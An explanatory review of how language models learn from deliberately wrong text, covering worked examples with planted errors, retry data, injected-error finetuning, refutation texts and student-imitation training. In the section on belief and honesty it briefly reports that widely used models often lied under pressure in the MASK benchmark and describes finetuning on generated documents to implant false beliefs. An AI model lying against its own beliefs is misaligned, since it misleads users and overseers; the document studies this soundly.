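# What Language Models Learn from Text That Is Wrong on Purpose

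## What is deliberately wrong text, and how do models learn from it?

Deliberately wrong text contains something its author knows is false and includes to teach, test or practise something. Schools produce a lot of it, including find-the-mistake exercises, worked solutions with a planted slip, the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, and essays arguing for a randomly assigned side. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include teaching material. A model trained on a planted error might come to treat it as true, or it might learn only that errors of this sort appear in exercises.

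One error from school arithmetic can stand for the rest. A pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately, and gets 2/5 where the right answer is 5/6. Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting Misconceptions*, trace such errors to "natural number bias", the habit of treating the two parts of a fraction as independent whole numbers. A teacher can put the error on paper in at least five forms:

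1. With a correction in the next line: "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. No, the denominators differ. 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6."
2. In an exercise whose key is in another document: a worksheet asks pupils to check "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5", and only the teacher's guide has the answer.
3. In a flawed worked example with no comment: the solution goes through the false addition step by step and stops at 2/5.
4. Under a warning: "The following solution is false."
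5. In the mouth of an assigned speaker: a pupil who must defend 2/5 in a class debate argues that one part of two and one part of three make two parts of five.

The truth can appear a few words after the error, before it as a warning, in a different document, or nowhere at all. In the debate, the only clue to the error may be that the speaker did not choose which side to argue.

### Why teachers print errors at all

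People learn slightly more, on average, from erroneous examples than from correct ones or plain problem-solving. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that made this comparison and found an average gain of 0.136 standard deviations. Learners gained more when the material explained the error, or prompted them to explain it, than when it did neither.

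The evidence for using incorrect examples is weaker in mathematics. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations from worked examples of all kinds, with larger gains from correct examples alone than from incorrect ones or a mixture. Prompts to self-explain reduced the benefit, which doesn't fit well with the result of Alemdag and colleagues.

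Prior knowledge seems to affect how much students learn from erroneous examples, though studies disagree about whether more of it helps. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues gave 75 undergraduates a computer tutor for fractions, which showed erroneous examples to 39 of them. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. Among the earlier studies they review, Heemsoth and Heinze taught fractions to sixth-graders over 11 lessons and found that only pupils with high prior knowledge gained from erroneous examples, while weaker pupils learned more from correct ones. Große and Renkl found that university students with little prior knowledge benefited only when the material highlighted the error. By contrast, *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (Barbieri and Devlin, 2024) recommends a combination of correct and incorrect examples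 for students with low prior knowledge, because the combination beat either kind alone, though problem-solving with corrective feedback worked just as well.

People learn more, on average, from refutation texts, which name a misconception, reject it and explain the truth. One example states the common belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US endangered species list, denies it, and then explains that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 learners and found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations over other learning conditions, mostly ordinary expository text. Adjusting for unpublished null results reduced the gain to 0.28. Dissertations showed a gain of only 0.11, which is some reason to take the lower figure seriously. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* reports no significant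 advantage over standard texts for medical students. Both groups improved, possibly because both texts contained the answer and an explanation. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from explaining the truth, whether or not the text also states the error.

### What training rewards

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token; an algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

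$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to $x_t$ based on the tokens before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss.

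The training loss does not depend on whether the text is true. Training on a document that continues "1/2 + 1/3 =" with 2/5 raises the probability of 2/5, just as training on one that continues it with 5/6 raises the probability of 5/6. If the same preceding text leads to 2/5 one time in ten and to 5/6 nine times in ten, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 10% to 2/5 and 90% to 5/6.

The model learns to predict each token from the text before it, and the five forms differ in what comes before the error. When a warning precedes the error, the model learns to predict 2/5 in the context of that warning. A correction that follows the error can only train what the model writes after an error has already appeared. Retry data is based on this idea and consists of solutions in which a wrong step is followed immediately by a retraction and the right step.

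Developers apply this procedure in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a predictive model that can simulate many kinds of writer and character, because predicting a forum thread well requires some model of the people in it. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA adds two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% as many. Prompting puts text into the model's input without changing any weights.

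Most experiments on wrong text use finetuning because pretraining a large model is so expensive. Their results may not apply to pretraining, where the model sees a wrong worksheet along with everything else in the corpus about fractions, while a finetuning set may contain little besides the worksheets.

### When a wrong answer stays with the exercises

Since the corpus mixes many kinds of source, a good predictor has to guess which kind it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over the kinds of source. With $c$ for the text so far, $w$ for the next token and $k$ for a kind of source, it reads:

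$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(w \mid k, c)$$

The first factor is how likely a source of kind $k$ is, given the text so far. The second is how likely such a source is to write $w$ next. In their example, the corpus consists of Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-like sentences in the context are enough to shift the prediction into a "Reddit mode". Whoever writes the context therefore controls which source the model treats as likely.

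The fraction error shows what follows. Suppose that 2% of the texts containing "1/2 + 1/3 =" are find-the-mistake exercises, which print 2/5 in 60% of cases. All other texts print 2/5 in 1% of cases, by accident, and every remaining text prints 5/6. Suppose also that 90% of the exercises carry the heading "Find the mistake", as do 0.1% of the other texts. After that heading, the probability of an exercise is

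$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.95$$

and the probability of 2/5 is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 57%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. (The fourth assumes that a text of either kind gets each sum wrong independently, at its usual rate.)

| Exercises among texts with this sum | What comes before the answer | Probability of an exercise | Probability of 2/5 |
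|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, mostly with heading | the heading and the sum | 95% | 57% |
| 2%, mostly with heading | the sum alone | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 2%, no headings | the sum alone | 2% | 2.2% |
| 2%, no headings | another sum with the same error, then this sum | 55% | 33% |
| 50%, no headings | the sum alone | 50% | 30.5% |

With headings, the model gives the wrong answer, 2/5, to an ordinary question barely more often than the 1% rate of accidental errors. Without headings, it does so more often. The increase is small when exercises are rare, and large when they make up half of the corpus's text on a topic, as they might for an obscure topic that survives mainly in textbooks. The increase is also larger when the text already contains an error of the same kind, because that error is evidence that the source is an exercise. A model that always gives its most probable answer would still write 5/6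 in every row but the first. On these numbers, 2/5 becomes more probable than 5/6 only when the probability of an exercise passes 83%.

The formula is exact for the corpus, but the evidence is mixed on whether trained networks follow it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model learns from examples in its prompt by inferring a hidden concept that they share, and reproduced the behaviour in models that they trained on a small synthetic dataset. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which models violated the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian predictor's expected future predictions to equal its present one when the order of the examples does not matter. Real models probably approximate the mixture and deviate from it in ways that nobody has fully described.

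*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly. The researchers trained tiny four-layer models from scratch on equations by several "agents", each identified by its own token at the start of the line. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. Truthful agents used the true one at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on equations that paired an agent with an operator it had never used in training. The models predicted true answers if the agent was truthful and false answers if it was untruthful. Whichever agent the prompt named, simple classifiers could recover both answers from the network's internal activations, the true one in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%.

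This worked only when the same agents were reliable across operators. In a second version, three agents had training examples for all four operators, but each was truthful on two of them, with little overlap between agents. The models then predicted false answers even for the most truthful agent tested. So a model can use the source to tell truth from error when reliable sources share something recognisable. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this was easier in their set-up than in real text, because a token named the source outright and the true and false answers were equally hard to compute. The second condition doesn't hold for the fraction error, since adding numerators and denominators is less work than finding a common denominator.

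### Belief, honesty and correctness

In this report, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and defends it across many contexts, whether or not the model has inner experience. A model that writes 2/5 under the heading "Find the mistake" has not shown that it believes 2/5 is correct. The definition follows *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model uses a claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly and whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. The paper adds a third criterion, that the claim looks like genuine knowledge in the model's internal activations.

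In one experiment, researchers used LoRA to finetune Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents that presupposed that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Across 24 false claims, models finetuned this way mostly kept to the claim when challenged, unless it was absurd. Models that had only received the claim in a prompt used it readily but often abandoned it when challenged. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. A model finetuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

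A model is honest when what it says matches what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false about a fact, and records the statement $S$. It then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and takes a consistent reply as the model's belief $B$. The model is inaccurate if $B$ is false. It lies if $S$ differs from $B$ and it intends the listener to accept $S$. By this standard, a model that believes 2/5 and says so is honest but wrong, while one that believes 5/6 but tells a pupil 2/5 is lying. A model that gives 2/5 because a teacher asked for a planted error is neither mistaken nor lying.

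Accuracy and honesty do not always go together in practice. Ren and colleagues prompted 30 widely used models on 1,500 such cases, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of them. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Much of the older research reports neither quantity cleanly because it relies on TruthfulQA. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely out of superstition or misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the training text. The best model tested, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one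 would expect if they had learned human misconceptions more faithfully. Ren and colleagues note that this trend has since reversed, with models larger than those tested scoring higher.

TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that never commits itself would get full marks for truthfulness. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that has learned a superstition as fact from one that is imitating the sort of person who believes it. Joshi and colleagues found some evidence for imitation. They used LoRA to finetune Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on true answers to 80% of the questions, and its truthfulness on the rest rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the finetuning seems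 to have changed which kind of speaker the model imitated more than which facts it had learned. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false premise.

Learned falsehoods can also be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. An experiment on deliberately wrong text therefore needs a comparison model that was not trained on that text, so that ordinary wrong guesses are not mistaken for learned falsehoods.

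## Does a model learn a mistake that is corrected at once?

A model pretrained on text in which errors are immediately corrected can make fewer errors than one pretrained only on correct text. The main evidence is a controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which pretrained small models on such text, called retry data. Finetuning existing models on similar data has had mixed results, and one attempt with multiplication and sudoku mostly failed.

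### School maths with planted errors

Ye and colleagues needed to know for certain which steps were errors and which were corrections, so they used iGSM, a collection of word problems that a program both writes and solves. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High equals the sum of those two numbers. There are a few more relations of this kind, and the task is to find how many backpacks Central High has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 makes 7 and the numbers stay small. The problems are hard because the steps must come in a workable order. Each sentence of a solution works out one quantity, and earlier sentences must already have supplied everything that quantity depends on.

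Models trained only on correct solutions mostly go wrong by starting to define a quantity before working out something it depends on, and the planted errors imitate this. Before each sentence of a solution, the program inserts such a false start with a fixed probability $p$, breaks it off, and adds a special token that means "go back". It may then insert another, again with probability $p$, before the correct sentence. In the backpack problem, a solution might begin to define the film studio's school daypacks, break off, and define its messenger backpacks instead. On average, $p/(1-p)$ errors precede each sentence, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.2$ and 1 at $p = 0.5$.

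The models used the GPT-2 small design, with about 124 million weights. They trained on about 39 billion tokens of medium problems or 52 billion tokens of hard ones. Within each comparison, every model trained on the same number of tokens. Errors make solutions longer, so the models whose data had the most errors trained on the fewest problems, which puts retry data at a disadvantage. The tests included problems longer than any in training, with up to 23 operations versus 15 for the medium set and up to 32 versus 21 for the hard set. A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

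| Error rate $p$ | All tests | All tests, errors masked | 23-operation problems | 23-operation problems, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Accuracy on the longest medium problems, in the version that puts the question before the facts, rose from 78% to 94% as the error rate increased from 0 to 0.5. On the longest hard problems, it rose from about 85% to 94%. Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text, so differences of a point or two mean little.

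The masked columns show the effect of loss masking, which lets the model read the wrong steps without training it to produce them. The model still learns to write the "go back" token after a wrong step, and then the right step. Masking made almost no difference to average accuracy. On the 23-operation problems, it raised accuracy by two to four points at the lower rates and lowered it by one point at a rate of 0.5.

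### Why the model rarely copies the errors

At an error rate of 0.2 without masking, the trained model made fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, even on long problems, while a ten-sentence training solution had about 2.5. The model had learned how common errors were, but it made few of them when generating text. Training pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so it should assign a false start a probability of 20%.

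Suppose, as Ye and colleagues do, that two quantities are ready to compute at some point in a solution and eight are not. At $p = 0.2$, the two correct continuations share 80% of the probability, or 40% each, and the eight wrong ones share 20%, or 2.5% each. A model that always writes the most probable continuation will therefore write a correct one.

Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. Temperature is a setting $T$ that changes each probability $p_i$ to

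$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and the model makes a false start 20% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, squaring the probabilities widens the gap between 40% and 2.5%, and the chance of a false start drops to 1.5%. That chance approaches zero as $T$ does.

At $p = 0.5$, the right continuations have 25% each and the wrong ones 6.25% each. Each right continuation is still four times as probable as each wrong one, but the margin is smaller, and at $T = 0.5$ the model would start a wrong continuation 20% of the time. In the experiment, models trained at this rate made two to four retries per problem. This may be partly because a model generates one token at a time. Several wrong quantities can begin with the same words, such as "Central High's", so their probabilities add up at the first token. Masking reduced the number of retries, as would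 be expected if the model wasn't trained to write the wrong names.

This explanation depends on the errors being random, so that no single wrong continuation gets much probability. A coherent error comes from one false rule that produces the same answer every time, as with 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. If 2/5 appeared first and was corrected afterwards in half the texts with this sum, the model would be as likely to write 2/5 first as 5/6, and at any higher rate it would be more likely to write 2/5. The correction would still teach the model to retract 2/5 after writing it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the model would avoid writing it.

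### Detecting an error is easier than repairing it

It is less obvious why errors help at all, since the same tokens could have been used for more correct solutions. Ye and colleagues first checked whether a model trained only on correct solutions could already detect its errors. They froze the model's weights, added a small classifier and a slight adjustment to the input layer, and trained both to predict from the internal activations whether the quantity just named was ready to compute. The classifier was right 99% of the time, and it caught about 60% of the much rarer cases in which the model itself had named a quantity too early. Their explanation is that the model can check a quantity's inputs more easily once it has written the name and its attention has shifted to the calculation.

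They then used the classifier to interrupt the model. Whenever the classifier flagged an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per problem. This raised accuracy on 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%, whereas pretraining on retry data raised it to about 95%. Part of the gap comes from the classifier's missed errors and false alarms, since a perfect detector would have helped far more. Trying again also relies on chance to produce a better step, while retry data trains the model on what to write after a wrong one.

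Finetuning taught this skill less easily than pretraining did. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and finetuned it with LoRA on retry data with an error rate of 0.2, using at least half as many tokens as in pretraining. Average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, compared with 91.8% before finetuning and 96.2% for a model pretrained on the same kind of data. Masking mattered more than it had in pretraining. With the smallest LoRA matrices, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.5%. Finetuning all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9% but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

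They conclude that correcting mistakes requires larger changes to a model than detecting them, and that retry data belongs in pretraining. The first conclusion seems well supported in this setting. The second is less certain, because finetuning all the weights worked. Also, the LoRA runs changed only the input embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, so they do not show what LoRA could do if it were applied to the rest of the network.

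### Errors that are cheap to make

Real solutions don't come with a program that can identify premature steps, so Ye and colleagues tried "fake mistakes", which need only a correct solution. They took a quantity from a later sentence, inserted it early as a false start, and followed it with the "go back" token. Some of these false starts are not errors, because the later quantity may already be computable. The method still raised average accuracy to 95.5% at an error rate of 0.1, close to the result with true errors. Ye and colleagues suggest that a helper model could rewrite ordinary maths text this way.

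At a rate of 0.5, however, fake mistakes reduced average accuracy to 74.6%, compared with 91.8% for the model trained on clean text. Masking did not help. A likely cause is that training on too many retractions of correct steps taught the model to abandon correct work. If so, retracting a correct step in the training text can do more harm than including a real error.

Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, applied the fake-mistake recipe to turning English questions into database queries. They trained all 1.5 billion weights of OpenCoder, an existing code model, on 9,135 examples with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. After training on clean reasoning steps, 54.7% of the model's queries returned the right result, compared with 58.7% when steps from later in the reasoning were inserted as errors at a rate of 0.2. Other rates gave between 56.5% and 58.7% in no clear order,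 so the benefit looks real but its size is uncertain. The reported error bars cover repeated generation from one trained model, not repeated training.

LoRA did badly here too, reaching at most 50.1%. But the clean model in that comparison was trained by updating all its weights, so the result doesn't show whether the retry data or LoRA itself caused the low score. Raczkowska and colleagues also found that the trained model was less confident just before a "go back" token than just after it, and took this as evidence of real self-correction. Random errors in the training data would produce the same pattern, because a model can't confidently predict a randomly chosen wrong step.

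### When injected errors fail

Wu, Kapur and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). They finetuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku puzzles. In 80% of the training solutions, every step was right. The other 20% contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The researchers excluded the errors from the loss and compared these models with ones finetuned only on error-free solutions.

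On multiplication, the injected errors improved accuracy by less than five points in every model. On sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points and Gemma gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut off solutions right after an error and let the models continue. Some of the errors came from the injection program, and others were mistakes that the cleanly finetuned version of the same model had made.

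The models handled injected and natural errors very differently. On sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of injected ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues say elsewhere that models almost always repeated errors they flagged but didn't fix, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Here too, Qwen often detected errors without correcting them, although training had covered both.

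### Realistic errors and realistic corrections

Wu and colleagues blame the difference between injected and natural errors, though they had tried hard to make the two alike. Given 10,000 attempts, their multiplication program reproduced at least 95% of each model's natural errors digit for digit. The wrong steps were therefore realistic, but their positions were random. An injected error can fall on a sum that is easy for the model, which can then correct it by writing what it would have written anyway. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation may well give the same answer.

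This would also explain part of the contrast with iGSM. In iGSM, correcting an error means choosing a different quantity, and writing down the wrong one makes it easier to see that its inputs are missing, whereas writing down a wrong sum adds no such information. Sudoku partly tests this explanation, because checking a move against the rules is easier than finding one. Two of the three models gained more on sudoku than on multiplication, but Qwen flagged natural sudoku errors at a low rate, which suggests that ease of checking is not enough.

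If realism is the problem, a model's own failures should make better training material. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models with 7 and 14 billion weights attempt 3,000 hard maths problems, then try again from the halfway point of their failed attempts. They finetuned the models only on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the failed first halves masked. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after finetuning on the same number of fully correct solutions. The larger model reached 45.3%, compared with 43.3% after finetuning on correct solutions.

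The advantage over correct solutions was small but appeared on all seven benchmarks at both sizes. This doesn't prove that the errors helped. Nobody checked whether the first half of a failed attempt already contained a mistake, and the model had failed every problem in the recovery set at least once, so the set was probably harder. The study also lacks a condition with random injected errors, which a direct test of realism would need. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) provides similar evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers. Starting training attempts from the beginnings of the model's own failed attempts made it better at recovering from early mistakes.

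The source of the correction may matter as much as the source of the error. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used a teacher model that could see the correct solution to write corrections for wrong beginnings. It kept only the corrections that passed a check and trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights on them. The models got better at predicting new corrections as they read more of them, but after 48 updates they were worse at finishing from a wrong beginning than models that had continued with the standard training method. In Chen and colleagues' method, by contrast, the model worked out its own corrections without seeing the answer. A correction that relies on knowing the solution, as a school answer key does, may be easy to imitate in form but hard to reproduce without the solution.

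### Training stage and masking

The training stage by itself explains less than Ye and colleagues suggest. *RetrySQL* calls its method continued pretraining, but training a finished model on 9,135 examples is usually called finetuning, and it helped. The amount of training may matter more. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on batches of four solutions, while the iGSM models on medium problems trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences. No one has yet run the multiplication task at the larger scale, so the multiplication models may have had too little training.

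Some evidence that pretraining matters comes from outside language. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models to read short protein sequences from laboratory measurements, using a dataset of 30 million examples. They inserted wrong amino acids, each followed by a "reflect" token and the right amino acid, and masked the errors. Averaged over nine species, the share of sequences the model got entirely right rose from 52% to 56% when pretraining included random errors. It reached 59% when the mix also included more plausible errors, taken from later in the same sequence, and 60% when 90% of the training sequences contained an error. Finetuning on random errors produced no gain, and the finetuned model never used the "reflect" token.

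But self-correction can't explain most of that improvement. The best model used the token in only 4.5% of sequences, and only 12.7% of those uses fixed an error, so self-correction helped in well under 1% of sequences. The constantly changing errors also seem to have stopped the model from memorising its training data.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found a similar pattern in language models. They finetuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on long solutions to about 6,000 maths problems, and varied from 0% to 100% the share of solutions that reached a wrong answer and then corrected it. The chance that the finetuned models would follow a wrong answer with a right one did not rise with this share, staying at around 4 to 6%. In a second experiment, training on solutions that reconsidered the answer more often raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average, but 3.75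 of those points came from better first answers.

That finding is more compatible with the iGSM results than it looks. Kang and colleagues count only what happens after a model first proposes a final answer. If a model takes back a wrong step before then, as the iGSM models do, their figures would show only a better first answer.

Finetuning can also teach a model to imitate self-correction without getting better at it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers used LoRA to finetune an 8-billion-weight Llama model on masked self-corrections. The model then started over more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement. The researchers deliberately disturbed the model's activations during the test, which may have limited how good any attempt could be.

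Masking does not explain why some studies succeeded and others failed. Wu and colleagues masked their errors and saw little benefit, while Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues masked theirs and saw gains. In iGSM pretraining, masking made little difference. The clearest case for it is LoRA finetuning, where training on the wrong steps did measurable damage. Masking is probably a sensible precaution when someone has already marked the errors, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary web text, where the errors are unmarked.

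### From small experiments to real corpora

No published work appears to have repeated the iGSM comparison in the pretraining of a large general-purpose model, and the closest studies from 2026 test something else. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trains a model on its own varied solutions to maths problems between pretraining and reinforcement learning. This improved the later results, but because the solutions were varied, not because they contained planted errors. *CSRP* (2026) is closer to teaching material. It continues the pretraining of a Chinese text corrector on 5.9 million samples, about 20% of them built from Lang8 and HSK, two collections of language learners' writing with corrections. However, it aims to make the model correct other people's sentences rather than avoid the same errors in its own.

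Models may already learn some of the skill from ordinary pretraining. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that some models show signs of rechecking their work before any reinforcement learning, which then makes the habit more frequent. It also notes that rechecking does not reliably correct errors. It is unclear how much of the habit comes from corrected mistakes in the pretraining data. Ye and colleagues suspect that such text is rare, because people usually delete mistakes they notice while writing, though teaching material is one exception.

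All these experiments concern errors in procedure, such as which quantity to compute next, how to carry a digit, or where to place a number in a grid. The iGSM errors are not false statements, because the program cuts each one off before it gives a value. In most of the tasks, a model can also check the step against the problem in front of it. If a history worksheet gives the wrong year for a treaty and corrects it in the next line, the model has no problem to check the year against, and the wrong year is a specific claim that it could remember. The iGSM result shows that reading corrected errors need not make a model careless in its reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the model would believe the wrong year.

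## What do flawed solutions teach when no correction follows?

Finetuning a model to reproduce students' mistakes can lower its accuracy on other questions, but finetuning on worked solutions that end in a wrong answer sometimes raises it. Differences in the training text partly reconcile these results. Most of the flawed solutions that helped contained much correct working, and the harm was greatest when nothing in the text distinguished the errors from ordinary answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompting or from finetuning models with 0.4 to 13 billion weights, and hardly any comes from pretraining.

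### Models trained to play students

The closest test on teaching material is *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk, 2024). It finetuned versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot model, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The training data was 648 conversations about college biology, with about 20,000 exchanges between a student and a tutor. The student's turns mix correct answers with misconceptions, which the tutor then corrects.

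The models were trained only on the student's turns, so they saw the tutor's corrections as context but were not trained to produce them. Loss masking in retry data does the reverse, leaving the errors in context and training the model to produce the corrections. Sonkar and colleagues call the result the "Student Data Paradox" because a tutoring system has to model students' mistakes, but learning to imitate students made the models less accurate.

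| Test | Weights | Before finetuning | Tutor's turns | Student's turns | Student's turns, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7 billion | 50.4% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 13 billion | 50.9% | 52.2% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| ARC (school science) | 7 billion | 53.2% | 52.1% | 40.6% | 45.5% |
| ARC (school science) | 13 billion | 57.1% | 57.3% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7 billion | 51.0% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% |
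| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 13 billion | 56.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 56.4% |

Models trained on the tutor's side of the same conversations lost almost no accuracy, so the damage came from playing the student. Sonkar and colleagues conclude that the damage affected both factual knowledge and reasoning, but the stable MMLU scores make the claim about knowledge doubtful. In the usual version of MMLU, a model only picks a letter, while ARC and TruthfulQA score the wording of each answer. The models probably still had the facts but had become more likely to phrase an answer as a confused student would. That would fit Joshi and colleagues' finding that finetuning on false answers changes which kind of speaker a model imitates.

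To limit the damage, Sonkar and colleagues put special tokens at the start and end of every student turn, as a cue that the words between them might be wrong. The tokens recovered 60% of the TruthfulQA loss in the smaller model and 44% in the larger one, but only 39% and 20% of the ARC loss. They also enclosed the student's correct answers, so they identified the speaker but not which statements were false. They are an early example of a source tag, a marker of a text's origin, type or reliability.

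### One misconception or ten

All three of these researchers later worked on *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shows when a learned error spreads. The study used linear equations, for which a program can write both a correct solution and one that follows a chosen misconception. One misconception multiplies only the last term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 3x + 8. Such errors are coherent, like 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. The researchers finetuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on correct solutions until the models solved at least 90% of the problems, then on 100 to 3,200 solutions that all followed a single misconception.

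The models learned the misconception, but they also got worse at equations to which it does not apply. For most misconceptions, adding one correct solution for every four flawed ones was enough to restore accuracy on those equations, and the models could still reproduce the error on the equations to which it does apply. The added examples were ordinary solutions in the same training set and did not comment on the flawed ones.

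Training on ten misconceptions at once did no such harm, even without added correct solutions. Overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98% as the number of examples per misconception increased from 100 to 800. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between error patterns helps a model tell correct reasoning from incorrect. A simpler explanation may be that the models tied each error to a cue in their instructions. Several of the ten misconceptions apply to the same equations, so a model can reproduce each one only if its instructions identify which to use. A request for a correct solution lacks that cue. A model that has seen only one misconception can reduce its training loss by making the same error everywhere.

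The result also weakens an argument in the 2024 paper. Sonkar and colleagues offered a proof that a separate "student model" would not be enough, because different students hold contradictory misconceptions. One might solve Ax = B as x = A/B and another as x = B − A, so developers would need a model for every consistent set of errors. The proof assumes that a single model has difficulty representing contradictory rules, but the models trained on ten misconceptions could represent them when given enough examples. With only 80 examples each, they reliably learned just one of the ten.

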